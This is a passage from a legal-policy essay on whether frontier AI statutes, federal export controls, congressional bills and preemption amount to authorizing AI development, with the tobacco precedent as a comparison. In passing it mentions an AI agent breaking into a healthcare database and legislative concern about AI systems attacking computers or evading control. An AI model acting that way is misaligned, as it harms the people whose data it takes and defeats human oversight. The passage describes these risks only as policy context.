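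The strength of the argument also depends on the practice at issue. It works best for releasing models that pose catastrophic risks, the main subject of SB 53's transparency reports. For AI systems that improve themselves, the companies can point to their duty to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but this falls well short of a decision that such use may continue. The argument fails for hacking, because a duty to report a break-in doesn't permit the break-in.

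The safe harbor defence would therefore probably fail, though a judge who was uneasy about the order the nonprofits want might find it attractive.

### Express authority to cause a nuisance

The companies could also try a defence specific to nuisance. Section 3482 of the Civil Code provides that nothing done "under the express authority of a statute can be deemed a nuisance". California courts have read this section narrowly for nearly a century.

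In *Hassell v. San Francisco* (1938), the city planned a building in a public park, and its charter gave the park commission the exclusive right to put up buildings there. The California Supreme Court held that this general power did not expressly authorize that particular building. In *Varjabedian v. Madera* (1977), a family complained about the smell from a city sewage plant. State law let the city run such a plant, but the court found nothing in the law that authorized the smell.

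People living near Los Angeles International Airport brought a similar claim about jet noise. The trial judge ruled in 1975 that section 3482 did not protect the city, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Greater Westchester Homeowners' Ass'n v. City of Los Angeles* (1976). The California Supreme Court agreed in *Greater Westchester Homeowners Assn. v. City of Los Angeles* (1979). It applied a test under which a statute protects a nuisance only if it authorizes the act in express terms or by the plainest and most necessary implication. A judge must be able to say that the legislature contemplated "the very act which occasions the injury". The court found that laws letting a city run an airport did not meet this test.

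Los Angeles at least had a statutory power to operate its airport, while SB 53 gives developers no power to do anything.

Even if a judge found an implied authority to develop frontier models, the companies would have to show that it covered the injuries in the complaint, such as an agent breaking into a healthcare database. They might point out that the legislature contemplated AI systems that attack computers or evade control, because it made developers report some of these incidents. But a legislature can foresee an injury without authorizing it, as it does when it requires drivers to report collisions.

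A permit would change the analysis because, as Severson explains, an act done under the express authority of a permit or licence can't be a nuisance under section 3482 either. In *Williams v. Moulton Niguel Water District* (2018), homeowners blamed a disinfectant in their drinking water for pinhole leaks in their copper pipes. Section 3482 protected the water districts because they had added the chemical under a health department permit.

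If California licensed frontier models, a company with a licence could use the same defence. This is a drawback for people who want licensing because they think disclosure is too weak. A licensing requirement would let an official refuse a dangerous training run, but once the official approved a run, the neighbours might lose their nuisance claim.

The airport case also shows that a plaintiff who overcomes a section 3482 defense may still be unable to stop the activity. The residents won damages for the noise, but the flights continued.

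### Leaving the choice to the legislature

The judge might reject both defences and still refuse to halt frontier development because, in the judge's view, elected lawmakers should make that choice. California courts call this abstention, and it doesn't depend on whether SB 53 permits anything.

In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital district lost money when a middleman responsible for paying its bills went bankrupt. It sued the health insurer that had set up the arrangement, calling the arrangement an unfair business practice. The appeals court declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to decide how California should finance health care, which it considered a complex question of economic policy for the legislature and regulators. The order sought in San Francisco would raise harder questions. The judge would have to decide when one model is more capable than another,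 supervise five companies' research indefinitely, and consider whether developers elsewhere would overtake them.

The plaintiffs could cite *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), in which an appeals court said that abstention is generally appropriate only if there is another way to resolve the dispute. No California official can stop a dangerous model, so if the court abstained, the nonprofits could ask only the legislature to act.

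In the 1996 case *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court*, a family claimed that electric and magnetic fields from nearby power lines endangered them and had ruined the value of their home. The state's utilities commission had studied the fields, found no proof of harm and ordered utilities to take only low-cost precautions. The California Supreme Court stopped the suit because a statute barred trial courts from interfering with the commission's policies. Frontier developers would like similar treatment, because SB 53 also responds to an uncertain risk with modest measures. But SB 53 has no provision keeping trial courts out, and it creates no commission with the power to require stronger measures.

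### What each ruling would mean

If the judge accepted the safe harbor defence, a court would have found that a frontier AI law permitted what the companies do. That would be the best evidence yet that such a law can authorize development, at least for the practices the legislature had considered. The ruling would also surprise many of the legislators who voted for SB 53, and they could override it by amending the law.

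If the judge rejected the defence but the nonprofits failed to prove a nuisance or an unfair practice, development would remain lawful only because nobody had shown that it broke an existing rule. The companies would still have only weak permission, and another plaintiff with better evidence could sue.

If the nonprofits won, the ruling would mean that SB 53 had been regulating something other laws already prohibited. The companies would appeal and ask the legislature for help. Legislators would then have to decide whether to authorize frontier development in the full sense, a choice they have so far avoided, because a bill to lift the injunction would have to permit that development expressly.

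If the court abstained, it would not decide whether frontier AI laws authorize the development they regulate. The companies could continue, and some people would take the dismissal as approval, but a judge who says that a choice belongs to the legislature has not found that the legislature made it. A dismissal because the nonprofits had lost no money or property would be even weaker evidence that the legislature had authorized the development.

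### The states' own suits

State governments are asking courts for narrower orders. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT and harming children. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. In October another eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

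Both requests would let development continue subject to conditions. If the overseer could refuse a new model, Florida's request would create something like a licence that only OpenAI needed. A judge would have created that requirement without a vote in the legislature. OpenAI objected to being singled out, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry". He said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without additional safeguards.

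A state could also sue over how a company tests its agents, without objecting to more capable systems. It could win even if a judge decided that SB 53 permits frontier development, because a law that permits an activity rarely permits carrying it out carelessly.

Bot Mutiny notes that the companies also face a separate case, in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A developer that wants to slow down without losing ground to its rivals may therefore prefer a government order to a private agreement.

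## Federal executive controls and the bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law specifically for frontier developers, yet in June 2026 federal officials decided whether the public could use two frontier models. The Commerce Department, relying on a 2018 export law, ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Eighteen days later the department relented. Once officials can block a model, their decision not to block it starts to look like permission, even without a statute written for that purpose. But this permission came from the executive branch, and Congress had no part in it unless it delegated the decision in 2018. The bills now before Congress would give the decision to different people, and several would take it away from the states.

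### The order, the letter and the preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

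On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, a model it had kept from wide release because of its hacking abilities. According to a story carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

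In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it thought someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

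On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

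### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks these events add up to a licensing system. The think tank published his argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration now sets the standards that models must meet, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. Conner reads the government's request to OpenAI as backed by a threat, because the company agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models it covers and who has seen its terms.

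People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime presented as voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) had pointed out beforehand that an order ruling out mandatory review was also creating the test that mandatory review would need.

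Conner considers the export controls a stark contradiction of section 3(c), but the text doesn't quite support him. That section's denial covers only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers unchanged, so Commerce could use an export law ten days later without breaching the order. The administration could also say that OpenAI agreed to its request and that the controls on Anthropic addressed a particular danger and soon ended. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis.

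In practice, then, an official could refuse, as under a licence. But a company with a licence normally knows what standard it met and can rely on the approval until someone revokes it for a stated reason. If the report about Fable 5 is right, Anthropic had the government's approval on Tuesday and lost the use of it on Friday. The order expressly creates no right enforceable against the United States. That makes the government's approval weaker than von Wright's toleration, in which the authority undertakes not to interfere.

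The process is also secret. Agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. Voters can't judge a decision whose terms they aren't allowed to read, though one could argue that the president's consent is democratic consent because Trump won a national election. OpenAI, which benefited from the approval, said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

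### What Congress granted in 2018

The order relies on no statute that would support mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose licensing without such a statute. The letter to Anthropic, however, cited a statute and a regulation, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The statute, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

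Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, though it had never sent one this broad. An early Lawfare analysis found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

The difficulty is that Commerce must treat a conversation with Fable as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But a user who types a question sees only the answer, not the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions,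 from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls.

Commerce's best answer is that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But in a similar case, the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The Harvard essay concludes that the letter's legal basis was "novel and uncertain". A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside.

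If a court upheld it, Congress would have delegated a real power over frontier models. That delegation would be plausible, because the 2018 act was meant for technologies that legislators couldn't yet list, and Commerce included artificial intelligence when it asked the public that November which ones to consider. But the power is only to restrain exports. A company that trains a model in Ohio with American staff and serves only Americans does nothing the act covers. Commerce makes no decision about such a company when it leaves it alone, much as the European Commission makes no decision about a model it has never examined.

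The return of Fable and Mythos is a better candidate for authorization because an official lifted an existing restriction, which is the clearest case under *Murphy*. But the official only allowed foreigners to access two finished models. The letter did not address whether Anthropic should train a more capable successor.

The Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill, would let Commerce control remote access to items covered by the export rules. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a further sign that Congress thinks the department lacks this power now. But a pending bill is weak evidence of what Congress thinks, since its sponsors may only want to remove doubt about whether the department has the power. A stronger reason for caution is the U.S. Supreme Court's holding in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a question of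 great economic and political importance. If the 2018 act is too vague to support a licensing system for AI, it can't count as the nation's consent to AI either.

According to the Harvard essay, Congress appears to have ratified the idea of deemed exports by leaving it in place. If Congress watches the administration approve models for several years and does nothing, lawyers may one day argue that Congress has ratified model releases in the same way.

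### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

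*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the first deadlines, which were announced on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

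The accord assumes that development will continue, and the president endorsed that by signing it. But he gave up no power to refuse it, and the companies gained no protection from anyone. Congress took no part, though Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, attended the meeting. The signers left the legal question for later, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

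### What each bill would decide

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems, without setting federal rules to replace them. The Senate turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money for broadband and AI, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

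Senators were less united than the margin suggests. A compromise with the moratorium's supporters had just collapsed, and Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted with the majority once he had lost. Much of the debate concerned children's safety online and musicians' control of their voices, and no state had a frontier statute yet. The vote still matters because senators rejected a plan to protect AI development from state laws without regulating it federally.

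Three months later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not override state laws. At first it would require only participation, with no score that a model must reach. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and would consider options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. The bill thus creates a demanding form of registration and leaves Congress to decide later whether the government can refuse to allow a model's deployment.

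By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, and Bullis (2026) picked out five in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI oversight. Conner considers it an early attempt at the kind of law he wants, one that might let the president temporarily restrict a model but would require disclosure and allow court review.

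In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Other House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

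In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This draft, too, would override state AI laws.

Under Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the government rather than on the developer, as a licence would, so the government would lose if nobody could tell whether the model was safe. Requiring the risk to be imminent makes the government's case even harder to prove, because the worst scenarios involve models whose dangers might appear only after months of use. Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved, because it had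 lost two models in June to a letter that gave no detailed explanation. In its statement that day, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Critics could agree with that and still want a lower threshold than imminent catastrophic risk.

The draft would also have displaced some state laws. The Next Web reported that after safety advocates objected, Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

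| Proposal | Default rule for releasing a frontier model | Who could refuse | State law displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | Lawful | Nobody, for ten years, unless Congress acted again | Most AI regulation |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Unlawful until the developer joins federal testing | Nobody on the merits | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan | Lawful, with audits twice a year | Nobody by means of the audits | Laws on AI development, for three years |
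| Senate draft, September 2026 | Lawful, with a duty of care | The federal government | AI laws |
| Anthropic draft | Lawful | A judge, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk | Some, in wording Anthropic has promised to change |

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### Why preemption matters most

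When one legislature in a federal country does not forbid an activity, another still can. A company can train a model in Texas today because Congress, Texas and the local county have not forbidden it, but any of the three could. California could also forbid the sale of the model to Californians. The country has fifty state legislatures and about 90,000 local governments. So far they have only tolerated frontier development, and any of them can stop tolerating it without the others' consent.

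Congress can override state bans by statute, since the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Often it sets only a minimum and lets states be stricter. If it voids state bans and imposes none of its own, it protects development from every other legislature in the country. Developers then have a right, in von Wright's sense, against all of those legislatures, as airlines did in the Supreme Court's example in *Murphy*. European developers probably have a similar right against 27 governments because of maximum harmonisation.

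A federal law that voids state bans would also be hard to describe as only a set of duties. A state disclosure law leaves open whether development should be allowed, but voiding state bans decides that question for the states. If the federal law also creates no federal power to block development, nobody can block it until Congress acts again. Preemption is therefore better evidence of authorization than the number of duties in a bill. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would impose far more duties on developers than the 2025 moratorium would have, but for three years it would protect them from the states in much the same way.

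Suppose Vermont bans training above 10^26 operations because its legislators fear losing control of a model. The ban would survive the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would void it for three years, since GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws related to AI development. The Senate negotiators' draft would probably void the ban too, but it would let a federal official stop a dangerous model, so the public would have one possible source of refusal instead of fifty. The effect of Anthropic's draft on the ban would be unclear until the company rewrote it.

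A state's reason for a ban can matter as much as the ban's effect in deciding whether federal law preempts it. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had justified it by the unknown cost of disposing of nuclear waste. Federal law reserved reactor safety to the federal government, and the Court said that a state couldn't ban plants out of fear of radiation. If Congress preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk, Vermont might pass its ban again and cite electricity prices as the reason.

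A broad clause could also affect lawsuits. The nonprofits in San Francisco are suing under state law, and whether a federal statute would end their case could depend on whether "state law" in that statute includes judge-made rules, such as nuisance, or only statutes and regulations.

The president can't invalidate state AI laws by himself. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the order against these laws that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, after Republican attempts to attach a moratorium to must-pass bills had failed. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that the order doesn't invalidate any state law. It directs agencies to issue guidance and attach conditions to funding, and a new Justice Department task force is to challenge state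 laws in court. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore remain valid unless a judge strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption also argue from democracy. Frontier models cross state borders, and so would a catastrophe caused by one. When California regulates companies that serve the whole country, its rules affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. A Vermont ban on training frontier models would mostly move the training elsewhere. On this view, Congress should decide because it is the only legislature that everyone affected in the United States helps to elect.

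OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as Trump's order, builds on this. It states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that representative government should make them. OpenAI proposes what it calls reverse federalism, in which Congress would adopt the common core of the rules that states have tried out in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and annual audits. Once that framework is in place, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. States would still regulate subjects such as child safety and electricity.

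The federal law would go further than state laws have. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match, so its tests could be much more informative than any that California or New York could arrange. CAISI would also track how much AI has begun to speed up its own development, which OpenAI thinks may become the defining problem of frontier safety.

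But CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", though it could recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Each lab would therefore still decide when to release its next model, although the blueprint says that no lab should decide the pace of AI.

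OpenAI could answer that evaluations give Congress the knowledge to act later, and that elected members should decide, with civil servants only advising them. That is a respectable view of who should decide, but it works less well once states are barred from acting. Congress passes few major laws on technology, and a developer would benefit from every year that Congress failed to agree on one. In the meantime, if a CAISI report described an alarming risk, a state could do nothing about it.

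If Congress enacted the blueprint as written, however, nobody could fairly call frontier development unauthorized. Members would have considered the catastrophic risks by name, required tests for them, denied officials the power to stop a release based on the results, and prevented the states from acting instead. This would be a far clearer decision than California's or New York's. Whether it counted as democratic governance would depend partly on whether members knew what they were voting for.

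### Certificates in exchange for immunity

Preemption of state statutes can still leave developers open to lawsuits. OpenAI accepts this to a degree in its blueprint, where it opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, would give developers more protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that a public body license private organizations to write safety standards and certify developers who meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

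The scheme resembles the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, except that Hadfield and Clark would require developers to take part, while Ball relies on the immunity to attract them. He worries that without it, judges and juries with little technical knowledge will make AI policy case by case, after the harm, and developers will have no way to know the standard in advance. As a safeguard, the public body could revoke a careless certifier's licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their immunity.

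This goes further toward permitting development than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both preserve existing remedies. Suppose a terrorist uses a certified model to make a nerve agent. The victims' families could sue the terrorist, but they couldn't ask a jury whether the developer should have released the model. The legislature would have decided in advance that the families must bear the loss. Congress made a comparable choice in 1957. Companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors without a limit on their liability for accidents, so Congress capped it, which is hard to read as neutral about whether reactors should be built.

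Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, takes the opposite view. He has argued that liability should be at the centre of AI governance, because a developer who must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no rule covers. A certified developer would have much less reason to look beyond the certifier's list. Critics can also point to the credit rating agencies, which competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top ratings to many securities that failed in 2008. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees would face the same temptation. Revocation is also a weaker threat than it appears, because withdrawing a large certifier's licence would expose several of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits on the same day.

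Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, Ball's scheme would give someone the power to refuse, but that would be a private body the developer had chosen. A developer that failed certification would lose only the immunity and could still release its model. The public's only decision would be the legislature's original vote to offer immunity in exchange for certification. A legislator who voted for it would have agreed that some victims of the misuse of certified companies' models should go uncompensated so that development can continue.

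## Cigarettes: when a US court read regulation as permission

Between 1965 and 1992, Congress passed six laws on smoking and health. They required companies to print warnings, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, ordered reports on addiction and pressed the states to stop sales to minors. None of them granted anyone permission to sell cigarettes. In 2000, the U.S. Supreme Court still held that by passing them, Congress had decided that cigarettes would stay on sale. Judges might one day read frontier AI laws the same way, as a decision to allow the development they regulate.

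### An agency changes its mind

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a 1938 statute on food, drugs and medical devices. The statute's definition of a drug includes anything other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the agency told Congress that the definition didn't cover tobacco unless the seller made health claims. In the early 1990s it obtained internal documents showing that cigarette manufacturers knew what nicotine does to the body. In a 1972 document, an industry scientist urged executives to think of a cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". In August 1996 the FDA announced that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it.

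The FDA's rule let adults keep buying cigarettes. It banned sales to anyone under 18, kept vending machines out of places open to minors, and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and they won 5–4 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

### From warning labels to a decision

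Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, began with the FDA's own finding that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The 1938 statute forbids the sale of any device that is dangerous to health when people use it as the label suggests. It also requires the FDA to approve the riskiest devices before sale, and only with reasonable assurance that they are safe, which nobody could give for cigarettes. O'Connor reasoned that if the statute covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them.

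The FDA had anticipated this problem. It argued that leaving cigarettes on sale was safer than banning them, because under a ban addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal or buy more dangerous cigarettes on a black market. O'Connor replied that this argument compared one policy with another, whereas the statute required the FDA to determine whether the product is safe for the person who uses it.

O'Connor then argued that Congress had ruled out a ban. The 1965 labelling law declared a policy of informing the public about the hazards of smoking while protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with that. Congress passed it a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so members knew about the danger and still required only a label. O'Connor wrote that the six laws shared a "collective premise" that tobacco products "will continue to be sold in the United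 States". She concluded that the 1938 statute couldn't cover cigarettes, because it would require a ban and the later laws ruled one out.

A duty to print a warning implies permission to sell only when combined with another premise, and the same is true of a duty to report on a training run. O'Connor took this premise from the 1965 declaration about protecting commerce. Without it, the six laws would show only that Congress expected cigarette sales to continue.

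O'Connor also relied on the fact that, each time Congress legislated on tobacco, FDA officials had told it they had no power over tobacco. Congress declined to pass bills that would have granted that power, and it barred agencies from requiring any health statement on cigarette packs beyond the one Congress had prescribed. When a federal judge held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes, Congress took that power away in 1976. O'Connor concluded that Congress had ratified the FDA's denial. She added that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion", an argument the Court later developed into the rule it applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

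### The dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the case was simple because nicotine affects the body, the manufacturers intend it to, and the purpose of the 1938 statute is to protect health. LSU's *Reading a case closely* reproduces his opinion alongside the majority's, with a law teacher's notes.

Breyer denied that the statute required a ban, since its section on banned devices says only that the FDA "may" ban a device. He gave a hypothetical in which unregulated smoking kills four people in a thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because of the black market. A health statute that forced the agency to choose the ban would, he argued, be perverse. The teacher's note in LSU objects that the FDA has phased out dangerous drugs gradually but has never kept one on sale for fear of a black market. I think Breyer's second answer is harder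 to rebut. He argued that even if the statute did require a ban, that would limit what the FDA could do about cigarettes but would not show that it had no power over them.

Breyer pointed out that none of the six later laws mentions the FDA's authority over tobacco. Congress had failed to pass bills giving the agency that authority, but after 1995 it had also failed to pass bills taking it away. It had expressly addressed the question only once, in a 1997 law that it said should not be read to affect whether the FDA had any such authority. Breyer thought the assumptions of individual members had never become law, writing that a "legislative atmosphere is not a law" unless some word or phrase in a statute embodies it.

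Breyer was persuasive on the FDA's authority, a question Congress had left open in 1997. He said much less about the 1965 declaration, the majority's best evidence that Congress wanted cigarettes to stay on sale. He could have answered that the declaration set policy only for labels and advertising.

### Ratification and silence

The idea that a legislature can ratify someone else's interpretation of a law predates the tobacco case. Courts presume that legislators know how judges and agencies have interpreted a statute. If legislators then re-enact the statute unchanged, or build on it, courts may treat them as having adopted that interpretation.

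The majority's main precedent was *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). In 1970, the tax authorities had announced that racially discriminatory private schools could not be tax-exempt. Bills to reverse the policy failed, and in 1976 Congress passed a law denying exemptions to social clubs that discriminated. The Court held that Congress had ratified the policy on schools, since every member must have been "abundantly aware of what was going on".

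The same Court has often warned against this kind of inference. Breyer cited a 1990 pensions case, *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV*, in which the Court called the views of a later Congress "a hazardous basis" for inferring what an earlier one meant. A bill may fail because members oppose it, because they think existing law already does what it proposes, or because the session ends. In *Girouard v. United States* (1946), the Court let a conscientious objector become a citizen despite earlier rulings that Congress had left alone for years. The Court said it was "treacherous" to find a rule of law in congressional silence alone.

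O'Connor accepted these warnings. She wrote that the majority relied on six statutes Congress had enacted, not on its failure to act, although she spent several pages on the failed bills. Her distinction between enacted statutes and failed bills is sound, and it helps with frontier AI. An enacted disclosure law shows more about whether Congress approves of frontier development than the AI bills that lapse when this Congress ends, which will show very little.

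Ratification also requires the agency to have a settled position. The FDA and its predecessor had denied having power over ordinary tobacco products since 1914, including repeatedly in testimony to Congress. No agency has a comparable record on frontier AI. If officials told legislators every year that they had no power to stop a training run, and legislators kept responding with more reporting duties, the record would start to resemble the one on tobacco.

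The ruling doesn't bind state courts that interpret state laws, and SB 53 alone would give a judge much less to work with. It is a single statute, and its findings refer to balancing benefits and risks but contain no commitment to protect the industry as far as possible. For anyone who thinks the decision is still open, the larger danger is that such laws accumulate. The members of Congress who voted for a warning label in 1965 were not voting on whether the FDA could regulate cigarettes in 1996. Legislators who pass a fifth or sixth AI disclosure law could similarly give a court enough to find a permission that none of them voted on.

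### What Congress did in 2009

Nine years after the ruling, the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (U.S. Congress, 2009) gave the FDA the power that the Court had denied it. The Act also removed the dilemma on which O'Connor had built her argument. The FDA now decides whether a cigarette rule is appropriate for protecting public health, counting both smokers and non-smokers, rather than whether cigarettes are safe. It can therefore regulate a product that it knows to be deadly.

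Congress kept for itself the power to ban all cigarettes or require makers to reduce nicotine to zero, and denied it to the FDA "because of the importance" of such a decision. The FDA can recall a tobacco product only for a defect that tobacco products don't ordinarily have, so it can't recall cigarettes for the ordinary danger of smoking. One of the Act's stated purposes is "to continue to permit the sale of tobacco products to adults". The Act thus states explicitly the permission that O'Connor had inferred from warning labels, which makes it a strong permission in von Wright's terms.

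In the same Act, Congress barred companies from presenting this permission as an endorsement. It found that consumers are likely to be misled if a manufacturer suggests that the FDA has approved or inspected its product. Section 331(tt) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code therefore prohibits statements to consumers that convey, or would mislead them into believing, that the FDA has approved a tobacco product, endorses it or considers it safe. It also prohibits telling consumers that a product is safe or less harmful because the FDA regulates it or because it complies with FDA rules. This can cover true claims. If the FDA limited a poison in cigarette smoke, cigarettes that met the limit might be a little less harmful, but the manufacturer couldn't advertise them as safer for that reason.

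The two provisions are consistent, because a legislature can permit an activity without endorsing it. Congress decided that adults may buy cigarettes, but it did not want anyone to think this meant smoking was acceptable.

### The companies' right to claim approval

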